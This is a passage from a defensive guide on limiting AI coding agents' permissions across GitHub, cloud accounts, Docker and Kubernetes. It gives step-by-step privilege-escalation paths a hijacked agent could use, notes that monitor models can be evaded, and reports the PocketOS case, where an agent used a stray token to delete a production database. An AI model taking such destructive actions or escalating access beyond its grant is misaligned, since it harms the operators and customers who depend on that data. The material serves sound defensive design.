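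6. A second model, in a job without write access, examines the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops.
7. Separate jobs carry out the approved proposals, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that adds a comment can write issues but can't change code.

A hijacked agent can propose a harmful action but can't carry it out. In the 2025 case, such an agent could still have read the malicious issue, but to publish the private code it would have had to propose a permitted operation that passed the checks. The image leak would have failed sooner, because creating a public repository wouldn't have been a permitted operation.

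The checks vary in strength. A limit of three pull requests holds whatever the agent writes. The filter for secrets recognises credentials but may miss a customer's name in an error message. The second model reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so the attacker can try to mislead it too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites research in which adaptive attacks got past model-based monitors of this kind. The second model makes sense as an extra check, but a team shouldn't widen the agent's permissions because of it.

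Whether an agent can be kept away from secrets also depends on the set-up. Many coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host, and GitHub offers a more permissive mode that provides them. In that mode the agent can read and write the host's home folder and receives some of the host's environment variables. GitHub hides selected paths, but if an earlier step saved a login file elsewhere in that folder, the agent may be able to read it. GitHub also warns that the proxy holding the model's key doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling it. Malicious code there can't read the key, but it may be able to send requests with it.

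Staging makes build repairs harder. The agent's changes reach GitHub only after it has stopped, so it can't upload an attempted repair, read the pipeline's log and try again in the same run. It has to run the tests in its own container, which may differ from the pipeline's machine in the way that made the build fail.

To avoid endless loops, GitHub doesn't start new workflows for most events triggered with `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If a staged job opens the pull request with that token, the tests don't start automatically. If the job uses a personal token instead, they do, but the agent's test scripts then run before anyone has read them.

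### A GitHub set-up for the invoicing agent

The shop can combine parts of both designs. The agent repairs the build and runs the tests in its virtual machine, then passes the changes to the upload tool. The tool rejects changes to workflow files, uploads the rest to a branch with the agent's prefix and opens a draft pull request. It uses an installation token that lasts an hour and covers only that repository. GitHub runs nothing until a colleague has read the changes. The test job then runs with a read-only token and no secrets. If the build fails again, the tool returns the log and the agent tries again.

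Each attempt takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, which could become tiresome if a build takes six attempts to repair. Because the test job holds no secrets, the shop could reasonably let it start without approval if it blocks the job's access to outside sites other than the package registry. The shop can't relax the review before the merge, because the publishing job runs the merged code with the publishing key, and a harmful line in a build file that gets past the reviewer can still reach the key.

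## Cloud accounts

The invoicing agent reads staging logs stored in the shop's cloud account. The cloud provider checks every request against the account's access rules, so the shop can limit the agent to one service's logs, whatever the agent requests. But the rules come in several layers, and a seemingly minor permission can give the agent all the access of another identity.

### How AWS decides on a request

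Every request to Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes from an identity and specifies an operation on a resource. The identity is often a role, which in AWS a person or program takes on for a time-limited session. Several types of policy can apply to the request.

| Policy | Where an administrator attaches it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | To a role or user | Grants permissions |
| Resource policy | To a resource, such as a storage folder | Grants named identities access to that resource |
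| Permissions boundary | To a role or user | Sets the most that its identity policy can grant |
| Session policy | To one session, when it starts | Narrows that session |
| Organisation policy | To whole accounts | Limits what identities in the account can do, or what anyone can do to its resources |

AWS (2025) sets out the order of the checks:

1. AWS looks through all the policies that apply for an explicit deny, a rule that forbids the request. A single one is enough for AWS to refuse.
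2. The organisation policies, if there are any, must allow the request.
3. If a resource policy allows the request, that can settle the matter for some identities.
4. Otherwise the identity policy must allow it.
5. The permissions boundary must allow it, if the role has one.
6. The session policy must allow it, if the session has one.

AWS refuses anything that no policy mentions, except when the request comes from the account's root user, who has full access. When no resource policy is involved, a role can do only what passes every layer:

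allowed = (*I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) − *D*

Here *I*, *B*, *S* and *O* are what the identity policy, boundary, session policy and organisation policies allow, and *D* is whatever any of them explicitly denies. If the agent's role can read every log in the account but its session policy allows only the invoicing service's staging logs, the agent can read only those logs, even if somebody later widens the role.

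Resource policies complicate this because AWS adds their grants to those of the identity policy instead of using them as another limit, according to its *Policy evaluation logic*. The boundary and session policy still apply if a resource policy names the role, but not if it names the individual session, in which case only an explicit deny or an organisation policy can stop the request. A team could therefore be wrong to treat the boundary as an absolute limit.

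*Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, a guide from the training company KodeKloud, gives a sample session policy that allows two read operations and explicitly denies others, such as deleting a database. The explicit denials look redundant unless a resource policy grants access to the session by name, since the session policy otherwise excludes whatever it doesn't allow.

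### A policy for the staging logs

AWS's log service, CloudWatch Logs, keeps a program's messages in a log group. Each group contains log streams, typically one for each running copy of the program. This identity policy lets the agent search the invoicing service's staging group and read its streams:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:FilterLogEvents",
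      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:invoicing-staging"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:GetLogEvents",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:invoicing-staging:*"
    }
  ]
}
```

| Line | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| `Version` | Nothing; it gives the version of the policy language |
| `Effect` | Nothing by itself, but AWS refuses whatever the policy doesn't allow |
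| `logs:FilterLogEvents` | All other operations on the group, such as deleting it, exporting it or forwarding new messages elsewhere |
| The group's address | Other regions, other accounts and every other log group, including production's |
| `logs:GetLogEvents` | Writing false messages to a stream, or deleting one |
| The address ending in `:*` | Streams in any other group |

The two addresses differ because AWS checks a search against the log group and a read against the log stream. AWS's *Using identity-based policies (IAM policies) for CloudWatch Logs* explains that an address must match the type of resource the operation works on. If the type is wrong, the request fails, and a developer may be tempted to replace both addresses with `*`, which would fix the error but also open the production logs.

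The policy also leaves out two permissions that an administrator might add without much thought. `logs:DescribeLogGroups` lists the account's log groups. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon CloudWatch Logs* shows no way to limit it to one group, so the agent's tool should have the group's name built in. `logs:Unmask` reveals data that CloudWatch has hidden. Without it, the agent can't see passwords or customer details that the shop has set CloudWatch to detect and hide, though it will still see any that CloudWatch fails to recognise.

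Ready-made policies are usually broader than an agent needs. AWS's read-only policy for its log service covers every log group in the account. Its sample policy for a single log group applies only to that group, but includes permission to delete it. A team that copied the sample for its agent would still need to restrict the operations it allows.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure also refuse requests that no rule allows, but they arrange their grants differently. An administrator grants a role at one level of a hierarchy, and everything below that level inherits it. In Google Cloud the levels run from the organisation through folders and projects to single resources. In Azure they run from management groups through subscriptions and resource groups. If the shop grants its agent a log-reading role on a folder that contains both staging and production, the agent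 can read the logs of both, even if it also has a narrower grant on the staging project.

An administrator who wants to know what an identity can do in Google Cloud or Azure must look for grants at every level above the resource, because resources inherit them. AWS's organisation policies also apply from the top down, but they only limit access.

The providers also differ in how easily a team can narrow access for one task. KodeKloud matches AWS's session policies with short-lived, restricted-scope tokens in Google Cloud and custom role assignments in Azure. The Azure match is loose because a custom assignment lasts until somebody removes it. KodeKloud also matches AWS's organisation policies with Azure Policy and Google's organisation policy constraints. These matches are loose too, because both mainly control how people may set up resources, such as in which regions, and have less to do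 with who can read a log.

### Passing a role to a machine

Suppose one build fails only on a cloud machine, and the shop lets the invoicing agent start one to reproduce the failure. The machine needs a role so that its programs can use other AWS services. The shop therefore gives the agent two more permissions: to start machines and to attach roles to them. AWS calls the latter `iam:PassRole`. The account also contains a role that the shop's engineers use to deploy the production service. A hijacked agent could then proceed as follows:

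1. The agent asks for a new machine, attaches the deployment role and supplies a start-up script.
2. AWS checks that the agent may start machines and pass that role. Both checks succeed.
3. The machine starts and runs the script.
4. The script obtains the deployment role's credentials from the machine and uses them to change production.

AWS checks the script's requests against the deployment role's policies. The agent's own identity policy, boundary and session policy no longer apply, although the account's organisation policies do. A list of the agent's permissions would mention machines and roles but not production. Its effective authority is at least

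*A* = *G* ∪ ⋃<sub>*r* ∈ *P*</sub> allowed(*r*)

where *G* is what the agent's own role allows and *P* is the set of roles it can pass to a machine on which it controls the commands.

The shop can prevent this by letting the agent pass only one named role and giving that role no permissions the agent lacks. A policy condition can also restrict which services can receive the role. KodeKloud recommends explicitly denying the operations that create access keys or attach new policies, because an agent could use them to widen its own access directly. Google Cloud and Azure have their own permissions for attaching an identity to a machine, which need the same care.

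Some log service operations, including scheduled queries and message forwarding, also involve passing a role. This is usually less serious because the log service uses the role for a fixed purpose and doesn't run the agent's commands. It's still a reason not to grant `logs:*` together with an unrestricted `iam:PassRole`.

#### The metadata address

The script in the example got its credentials from a metadata service, which gives programs information about the cloud machine they run on. On all three providers, programs reach it at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from that machine. AWS also uses the service to provide temporary credentials for the machine's role, so developers don't have to store a key on the disk. But any process that can connect to the address can usually request those credentials.

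An agent that runs on a cloud machine may therefore have the machine's role as well as its own. If the shop ran the invoicing agent on a build machine whose role could publish containers, the agent could publish them too, however narrow the policy on its own role. AWS's newer version of the service requires a program to request a session token before it requests anything else. This blocks many attacks in which an outsider tricks a web server into fetching the address, but an agent that can run commands can make both requests.

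The safest choice is to give the machine no role. Otherwise, the team should block the agent's sandbox from reaching the metadata address and 169.254.170.2, which AWS uses for some containers. KodeKloud's sample network rule blocks both addresses and allows all others. This would protect the machine's role but wouldn't stop the agent from sending data to the internet, which the guide recommends blocking by default.

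### Signing in without a stored key

Programs outside the cloud, such as build jobs on GitHub, can't use AWS's metadata service. Many teams have given them a permanent cloud key instead. Federated identity removes the need for one, because the cloud provider accepts a signed statement from GitHub about which job is asking:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, which states the repository and branch it is running from.
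2. The job sends the token to AWS and asks to take on a role.
3. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role.
4. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials. In KodeKloud's example they last 15 minutes, and the request includes a session policy that narrows them to one task.

The trust policy needs as much care as the permissions. If the shop's publishing role accepts any job from the invoicing repository, a job on the agent's branch can also sign in, and that job runs test scripts the agent wrote. The trust policy should accept only jobs on the main branch, and the test job shouldn't be able to request an identity token.

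The invoicing agent's log tool can work similarly. For each failed build, a program outside the virtual machine starts a session with the staging-logs policy, and the agent never receives the credentials.

A separate role distinguishes the agent's requests from a developer's, as a separate identity does on GitHub. Whoever starts a session can also give it a name, such as the number of the failed build. AWS's audit log records that name with each request, which links the request to a task. But the log identifies the credential, not the program using it, so if the agent finds and uses a developer's key, the log will show the developer.

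### A separate account for staging

If the shop keeps staging and production in one AWS account and relies on the agent's policy to name only staging resources, a mistake in that policy could expose production. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, a request within one account succeeds if either the identity policy or the resource policy allows it. An administrator who writes `*` in place of the group's address therefore opens the production logs without anyone else's agreement.

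If production has its own account, the same mistake exposes only staging. A cross-account request needs permission from both accounts, so somebody in the production account would also have to grant access to the agent's role. Separate accounts also prevent an agent in staging from passing the production deployment role, because an identity can pass only roles in its own account. The shop can also attach an organisation policy to the staging account, which then applies to any roles created there later.

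A Google Cloud project or an Azure subscription can serve the same purpose, provided that no grant higher in the hierarchy covers both.

Connections between the accounts weaken the separation. Production may trust a role in staging because an engineer once needed it to copy a database. A developer's laptop may hold credentials for both accounts. Production data may also already be in staging, like the customer records that the shop copied there, and policies on the production account don't protect those copies.

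### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent crossed from staging to production with a single token. It was working for PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms and hosted its systems on the cloud provider Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, says the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.

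To do this, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete volumes in both staging and production. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored it had anyone known this. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and these seemed to be gone too. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

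PocketOS restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his post before the data was recovered. Leib (2026) reports in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway says the same. The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and repair work rather than the loss of three months of bookings. KodeKloud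 still reports that every backup was destroyed.

#### What the token covered

Crane and Railway agree on what the token could do but not on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane says every Railway token has full authority. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway says the token covered the whole account, and that PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a single workspace, or to a single project and environment. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

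A narrower token might not have saved the database. Except for a sign-in method for outside apps, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production service, PocketOS would have needed a production token, which apparently could also have deleted the production volume. Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation is therefore stronger than his other points about scope. In AWS, PocketOS could write a policy that allows only changes to domains.

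Short-lived credentials for each task would have prevented the PocketOS accident only if the team had also removed every old token within the agent's reach. KodeKloud claims such credentials would have made the accident "structurally impossible", but the agent used an old token from a file, not a credential issued to it for the task. An agent that finds a token can also bypass the fixed set of tools in Railway's tool server for agents and call Railway directly, although Abdelwahab says those tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Railway's systems treated the PocketOS request like any other authenticated request from a script.

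Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this explanation afterwards, when asked, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But such a guess would fit the rest of the story, and an inexperienced engineer might make it too.

### Recovery outside the agent's reach

PocketOS got its data back because Railway still had a copy that the token couldn't destroy. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy Railway used. PocketOS didn't know for two days that any recent copy existed, so it could hardly have been relying on one.

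Deletion protection and delayed deletion can both make it unnecessary to restore from a backup. With protection on, AWS refuses to delete a log group until somebody turns the protection off. That requires a separate permission, so the protection does little against an agent whose role includes it, as any role with `logs:*` does. With delayed deletion, the provider keeps the data for a while after accepting the request. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the delay there. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo it.

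Neither measure protects against overwriting, so the shop still needs backups. It should keep them in a third account, and the program that makes them should be able to add copies but not remove old ones. Nothing the agent can reach, including roles it can pass and tokens it might find, should grant access to that account. The shop should also restore a backup periodically to learn how long it takes and how much recent work is missing.

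### Permissions that nobody uses

The PocketOS token's permission to delete volumes had probably never been used before that Friday. Unused permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions. An agent that took over a typical identity would also get the unused 99 per cent.

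The figure shows how much of the access organisations grant had no observed use, but it doesn't show that they could safely remove 99 per cent of it. A permission to restore a database may go unused for three years and then become essential. The percentage also depends on the counting method. If a role allows 500 operations and its holder uses five, the result is 1 per cent, whether the other 495 list names or delete databases. One `*` in a policy can add hundreds of operations to the total.

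An identity can use a high percentage of its permissions and still be unsafe. For example, a program that deletes old files every night may use every permission it has, but it could do a great deal of damage if somebody gave it the wrong list of files.

There is less evidence on how often excess access leads to harm. KodeKloud reports that 76 per cent of organisations that scope their AI systems' access poorly had incidents, compared with 17 per cent of those that scope it well. But organisations that limit access carefully probably take other precautions too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of permissions.

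The shop can start a new agent with the two log operations and add others when a task fails without them, so it doesn't need usage figures for that agent. The figures are more useful for the old roles in the account, including any that an agent might be able to pass to a machine. The shop can begin by removing unused permissions to delete data, pass roles or change policies, and move the few it needs in an emergency to a role that only people can take on.

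## Containers and Kubernetes clusters

The invoicing agent also restarts pods in the staging cluster, so it needs some control over containers. Controlling containers gives an agent power over the machines that run them, whereas running inside a container limits what the agent can reach. If an agent in a tightly restricted container can also start new containers on the host, it can do more damage than an agent running under a developer's ordinary login.

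### The Docker socket

Docker manages containers through a daemon, a background program that normally runs as root, with full administrator rights over the machine. Other programs send the daemon commands through a socket, a special file that acts as a connection. When a developer types `docker run`, the command passes her request to the daemon, which creates and starts the container.

Some teams make the host's socket available inside the agent's container. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, gives a common reason, which is that test tools such as Testcontainers start a fresh database in a container for each run. The invoicing tests need a database too, so a developer at the shop might mount the socket just to get them working. A hijacked agent could then take over the host:

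1. The agent sends a request through the socket to start a second container.
2. The request tells the daemon to mount the host's entire disk in that container.
3. The daemon does so, because Docker lets a container share any folder on the host and doesn't limit what the container can do there.
4. The agent runs commands as root in the second container. It can read every user's keys, change system files or install a program that runs when the machine next starts.

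The Docker daemon is another confused deputy because it uses its root rights for anyone who can reach its socket, including an agent whose own container is working as designed. Docker therefore advises teams to let only trusted users control the daemon.

An agent can have the same power without a mounted socket. Membership of the host's `docker` group is enough, as the security firm Tenable warns in a check it publishes for a common Docker hardening standard. Many developers add themselves to this group for convenience, and a harness running under their login inherits that membership. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because the agent can still send commands through it. Docker also warns that if the daemon accepts commands over the network, containers may be able to reach it even when a firewall keeps other machines out.

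### Alternatives to the host's socket

In rootless mode, the Docker daemon and its containers run without root rights on the host. An agent that controls a rootless daemon can't change system files, but it can still mount any folder that the daemon's user can open. If that user is the developer, the agent can read her SSH keys and other projects, which are probably what an attacker wants from a laptop. Rootless mode protects more if the daemon runs under a separate account with no files of its own.

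A private Docker engine inside a virtual machine lets the agent use Docker freely without controlling the host. Docker's own sandboxes work this way. The agent has root in the virtual machine, and any container it starts runs there too. If it mounts the entire disk, it gets the virtual machine's disk, not the host's. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says containers weren't designed for the isolation agents need, according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026). He was launching a product built on virtual machines at the time, but the socket problem supports his point.

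Two connections can weaken this arrangement. A tool server that the developer registers locally runs on the host and, according to Docker, uses the host's engine to start any containers. Docker's sandboxes can also share a folder of agent skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts. An agent with write access to that folder can change a script that another agent later runs in a different sandbox. Docker describes the default access as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so a team should set it explicitly.

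The private engine also doesn't limit what the agent can do to other machines. Alderson gives the example of a staging database login that accidentally has administrator rights, which he says he sees often. In PostgreSQL, such a login can run commands on the machine that hosts the database.

The last option is to give the agent no Docker access. Datadog's *Docker daemon socket is exposed to containers* suggests dedicated build services as one replacement for the socket. The agent would submit its code, and the service would build the container and return the log.

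| Arrangement | What the agent can do with containers | What it could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Host's socket, ordinary daemon | Start any container on the host | The whole host |
| Host's socket, rootless daemon | Start containers without root rights on the host | Everything that the daemon's user can reach |
| Private engine in a virtual machine | Start any container inside the virtual machine | The virtual machine and whatever the team shares with it |
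| No Docker | Nothing | Nothing through Docker |

The invoicing agent can start without Docker because its virtual machine already includes an empty database for the tests. If a build fails while packaging the container, the shop can add a private Docker engine. The agent might then use its root access to undo the read-only setting on the virtual machine's disk, but the network limits would still apply because the proxy runs on the host.

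### How Kubernetes decides on a request

Every command to a Kubernetes cluster is a request to its API server to apply a verb to a resource. The verb `get` reads one object, `list` reads all objects of a kind, and `patch` changes part of an object. Most resources belong to a namespace, a named division of the cluster such as `invoicing-staging`. A few, including the nodes (the machines that run the pods), belong to the cluster as a whole.

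A role lists the actions (verbs) its holder may take on particular resources in one namespace. A cluster role can cover the whole cluster. Neither has any effect until an administrator binds it to a user, a group or a service account, which is an identity for a program. A role binding grants the permissions in one namespace, while a cluster role binding grants them across the cluster.

The unofficial guide *RBAC* describes the system as allow-only. What an identity *s* can do is

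allowed(*s*) = ⋃<sub>*b* ∈ *B*(*s*)</sub> rules(*b*)

where *B*(*s*) is the set of bindings that apply to *s*, directly or through a group, and rules(*b*) is what each one grants. An AWS administrator can cap a role with a boundary or an explicit deny, but a Kubernetes role can't take anything away. If the shop gives its agent a narrow role and an old binding gives every service account permission to read secrets, the agent has both.

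By default, Kubernetes puts a token in every pod, which programs there can usually read and use to authenticate as the pod's service account. An agent running in a pod therefore has the permissions of that service account and of any cloud role attached to that account. A team can keep the cluster token out of a pod by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`.

### Grants that allow more than their names suggest

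Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists permissions that let their holder gain further access. Several look harmless.

| Permission | What it seems to allow | What it also allows |
|---|---|---|
| `list` or `watch` on secrets | Seeing which secrets exist | Reading their contents |
| `create` on pods, or on resources that manage pods | Starting a program | Using any secret or stored data in the namespace, and acting as any of its service accounts |
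| `escalate` on roles | Editing roles | Adding permissions that the editor doesn't have |
| `bind` on roles | Assigning existing roles | Assigning roles more powerful than the assigner's own |
| `impersonate` on users | Testing what somebody else can do | Doing it |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Reading information about a machine | Running commands in every pod on that machine |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issuing a token | Acting as an existing service account |
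| `create` on persistent volumes | Adding storage | Reaching a node's own disk |
| `patch` on a namespace | Changing its labels | Loosening security rules that depend on those labels |

The `nodes/proxy` permission is the easiest to misjudge, because `get` normally allows only reading but here also allows running commands. These commands bypass the cluster's audit log and its admission checks, which examine new objects before the cluster accepts them. A reviewer who approved every `get` as read-only would let an agent run commands without leaving the usual record.

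A role that allows the wildcard `*` also covers any new kinds of resource that teams add to Kubernetes later. If the shop approves such a role in March and installs a database manager in June, the agent could then delete databases through that manager.

### Restarting the invoicing service

The shop runs the invoicing service as a deployment, a resource that keeps a set number of identical pods running. A deployment includes a pod template that specifies the image (the packaged program), the command to run and the secrets to supply.

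The usual way to restart a deployment is `kubectl rollout restart`. It writes the current time into the deployment's pod template, which causes Kubernetes to gradually replace the old pods with new ones. The command needs permission to `get` and `patch` the deployment, so an administrator who wants the agent to restart it will probably grant both.

However, a Kubernetes role can't restrict which part of a deployment its holder patches. A hijacked agent could use the same permission like this:

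1. The agent patches the template to use an attacker's image and adds other secrets from the namespace.
2. The API server confirms that the agent may patch deployments and accepts the change.
3. Kubernetes creates new pods from the changed template. The agent needs no permission to create pods, because the cluster does that for it.
4. The attacker's program reads the secrets and sends them out. If the pods have no internet access, it prints them to the staging logs, which the agent can read.

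The good-practice guide warns about creating workloads rather than patching them, but patching a template has the same effect because it makes Kubernetes create new pods. The agent's effective authority is at least

*A* = *G* ∪ *K* ∪ ⋃<sub>*s* ∈ *S*</sub> allowed(*s*)

where *G* is what its own role allows, *K* is what the namespace's secrets and stored data open, and *S* is the set of service accounts in the namespace. If one of those accounts belongs to a deployment tool with access to the whole cluster, so does the agent.

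Limiting the patch permission to the deployment named `invoicing` helps little. The agent can no longer change other deployments, but it can still configure `invoicing` to use any secret or service account in the namespace.

#### A narrower role

Deleting a pod also restarts it, because the deployment notices that one is missing and creates a replacement from the unchanged template. The agent's tool needs to list the pods and delete one:

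```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: invoicing-staging
  name: pod-restarter
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["list", "delete"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: invoicing-staging
  name: agent-restarts-pods
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  namespace: agent-tools
  name: build-repair-agent
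roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: pod-restarter
```

The role gives no access to deployments or secrets, so the agent can't change what the pods run. It also leaves out `pods/exec` and `pods/log`, which Kubernetes treats as separate resources from pods, so the agent can't run commands in a pod or read its output through the cluster. The agent's service account is in a different namespace, so a program in `invoicing-staging` can't run under that account.

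The role can still list pods, which returns their full definitions, including any password a developer typed directly into the settings. The shop should move such passwords into Kubernetes secrets so that the definitions contain only the secrets' names.

The agent can also delete every pod in the namespace, including those of other services. A pod that somebody created by hand, without a deployment, won't be replaced if the agent deletes it. Kubernetes can limit a permission to objects with particular names, but each replacement pod gets a new name, so the limit would stop working after the first restart. The shop can give the invoicing service its own namespace instead.

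Repeatedly deleting pods can keep staging down, even when the right pods come back. A rollout normally keeps some old pods running until new ones are ready, but deletion does not. The agent's tool should delete one pod, wait for its replacement and allow only a few restarts an hour.

| Way to restart | What the agent needs | What a hijacked agent could also do |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout restart | `get` and `patch` on deployments | Run any program with any secret or service account in the namespace |
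| Rollout restart of one named deployment | The same, for that deployment | The same, through that deployment |
| Deleting pods | `list` and `delete` on pods | Read pod definitions, interrupt every service in the namespace |
| Rollout restart with an admission rule | `get` and `patch` on the deployment, plus a rule that rejects every change except the restart time | Read the template, restart the service repeatedly |

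The admission rule suits a service that can't tolerate sudden deletions. It compares the old and new versions of the deployment, but if somebody writes it badly or removes it, the agent regains the whole patch permission. The narrow role doesn't depend on the rule, so a missing rule gives the agent no new power. The shop should choose the narrow role for a staging service that can be down for a minute.

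### What a namespace separates

A namespace separates its resource names and permissions from those of other namespaces. A role binding in `invoicing-staging` gives no access to `payments-staging`, and a pod can use secrets only from its own namespace. According to the good-practice guide, administrators should treat boundaries *within* a namespace as weak, so the shop shouldn't put a powerful deployment tool in the same namespace as the service the agent restarts.

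Pods in different namespaces usually run on the same nodes, and ordinary containers on a node share its kernel. The publication Superuser describes how an attacker who escapes from a container can move from the node to the rest of the cluster. The foundation that publishes Superuser manages a competing form of isolation, so it has an interest in the argument, but Kubernetes' own guide also advises keeping powerful pods off nodes that run untrusted ones.

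Namespaces don't separate network traffic either. A pod in one namespace can normally connect to a pod in another unless a team restricts it. A network policy limits which pods and addresses a pod can exchange traffic with. The cluster's network software has to enforce the policy, and some software ignores it without an error, so the team should test a connection that the policy is meant to block.

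After the role-based check allows a request, admission rules check what it would create. Kubernetes publishes the Baseline and Restricted standards for pods, which both forbid privileged pods, since these could take over their node. Neither standard would have stopped the attack through the invoicing deployment, because even Restricted, the stricter one, lets a pod use the secrets in its namespace.

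A separate cluster has its own API server, nodes, roles and secrets, so it limits mistakes much as a separate cloud account does. If an administrator uses a cluster role binding instead of a role binding to let an agent delete pods, the agent can delete them throughout the staging cluster but not in production.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate namespace | Separate permissions and secrets | Shared nodes and, by default, open network traffic |
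| Network policy | Limits on connections between pods and to outside addresses | Misuse of the connections it allows, attacks on a shared kernel |
| Admission rules | Limits on what a pod can ask for | Whatever the rules don't mention, such as ordinary secrets |
| Separate cluster | Separate nodes, administrators and API server | Credentials that work in both clusters |

A separate cluster wouldn't have protected production from an agent using the developer's open production session, so the tool that restarts staging pods should hold a credential for the staging cluster only.

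### Running agents in a cluster

A company that runs many agents may want the cluster to create and remove their environments. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for this. Its Sandbox resource manages a single pod with a fixed name and storage that can survive a restart. The company describes the pod in a template, and a program requests a copy when an agent needs one. Starting a pod takes about a second, according to Kubernetes (2026), so the project can also keep a pool of started sandboxes ready.

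Kubernetes' *Overview* describes Agent Sandbox as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to other software, such as gVisor or Kata Containers (Kata gives each pod its own small virtual machine). The team has to choose one, because Kubernetes' quickstart for the project uses neither by default. A team that follows only the quickstart will be running an ordinary container, even though the resource is called a Sandbox. In Red Hat's version, an administrator turns on Kata by setting one field in the template (Red Hat, 2026).

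The template has better defaults for identity and network access. According to the Kubernetes reference for the project, a sandbox made from a template gets no service account token unless the team asks for one. By default, it accepts traffic only from the project's router and can reach the public internet but not private addresses or the cloud metadata service. A team that creates a Sandbox directly has to set these restrictions itself.

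Open internet access is still too much for the invoicing agent, because the attack that added customers' names to a web address would work from such a sandbox. The shop would have to replace the default network rules with ones that allow only its own proxy, since a standard network policy filters by IP address and can't limit the agent to particular domains.

Some lifecycle defaults also matter for security:

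- A sandbox never expires unless the team sets a time. Even then, the default keeps the Sandbox object and its stored files, which could include a script that a hijacked agent planted. The shop should choose deletion.
- If the team tightens a template, the ready sandboxes in the pool keep their old pod settings by default. An agent could receive one without gVisor a day after the team made gVisor compulsory. The `Recreate` setting replaces unused sandboxes immediately, but no setting replaces those already in use.

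Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* includes a sample rule that rejects any Sandbox without gVisor. The rule also blocks root users, service account tokens and mounts of the node's folders, so a Sandbox can't mount the node's Docker socket. It checks every container in the pod, including those that run only during set-up, where an attacker might hide a privileged one. But it applies only to Sandbox resources, so an identity that can create ordinary pods could avoid it. The program that requests sandboxes should have permission to do only that, and the agent shouldn't hold that program's credential.

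According to *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026), Google has since developed a related system, Agent Substrate, which reached version 1.0 on its Kubernetes service in November 2026. The foundation that hosts Kubernetes accepted Agent Substrate into a programme also called Sandbox. That name refers to an early stage of project membership, not to how well the software isolates an agent.

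The shop gains little from either system while it runs one agent that already gets a fresh virtual machine for each failed build. If it later runs dozens of agents, it could move them to Agent Sandbox with Kata, preferably in a separate cluster so that an escaped agent doesn't end up on a node running the staging services.

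## How much access a task needs, and for how long

The invoicing agent now has narrow permissions on GitHub, the log service and the staging cluster, but it holds all of them all the time. To grant only what is needed, the shop has to know which permissions each task needs, ideally before the agent starts.

### Minimal sets of permissions

A set of permissions is sufficient if the agent can complete the task with it. A sufficient set *N* is minimal if the agent would fail after losing any one permission in it:

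complete(*N*), and for every *p* in *N*, not complete(*N* − {*p*})

A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions. Suppose the pipeline's tests call the staging copy of the invoicing service, which has hung. The agent can restart the pod, which takes a cluster permission, or change the tests to use a recorded reply, which takes permission to upload a branch. Each option needs one permission, so the shop can't choose between them by counting. It should prefer the restart, because a pod comes back within moments, while an upload puts new code into the pipeline.

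*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for tasks with more than one minimal set of permissions in tables that Microsoft and Google publish. It found them in between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, and in 3.2 per cent of Google tasks. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

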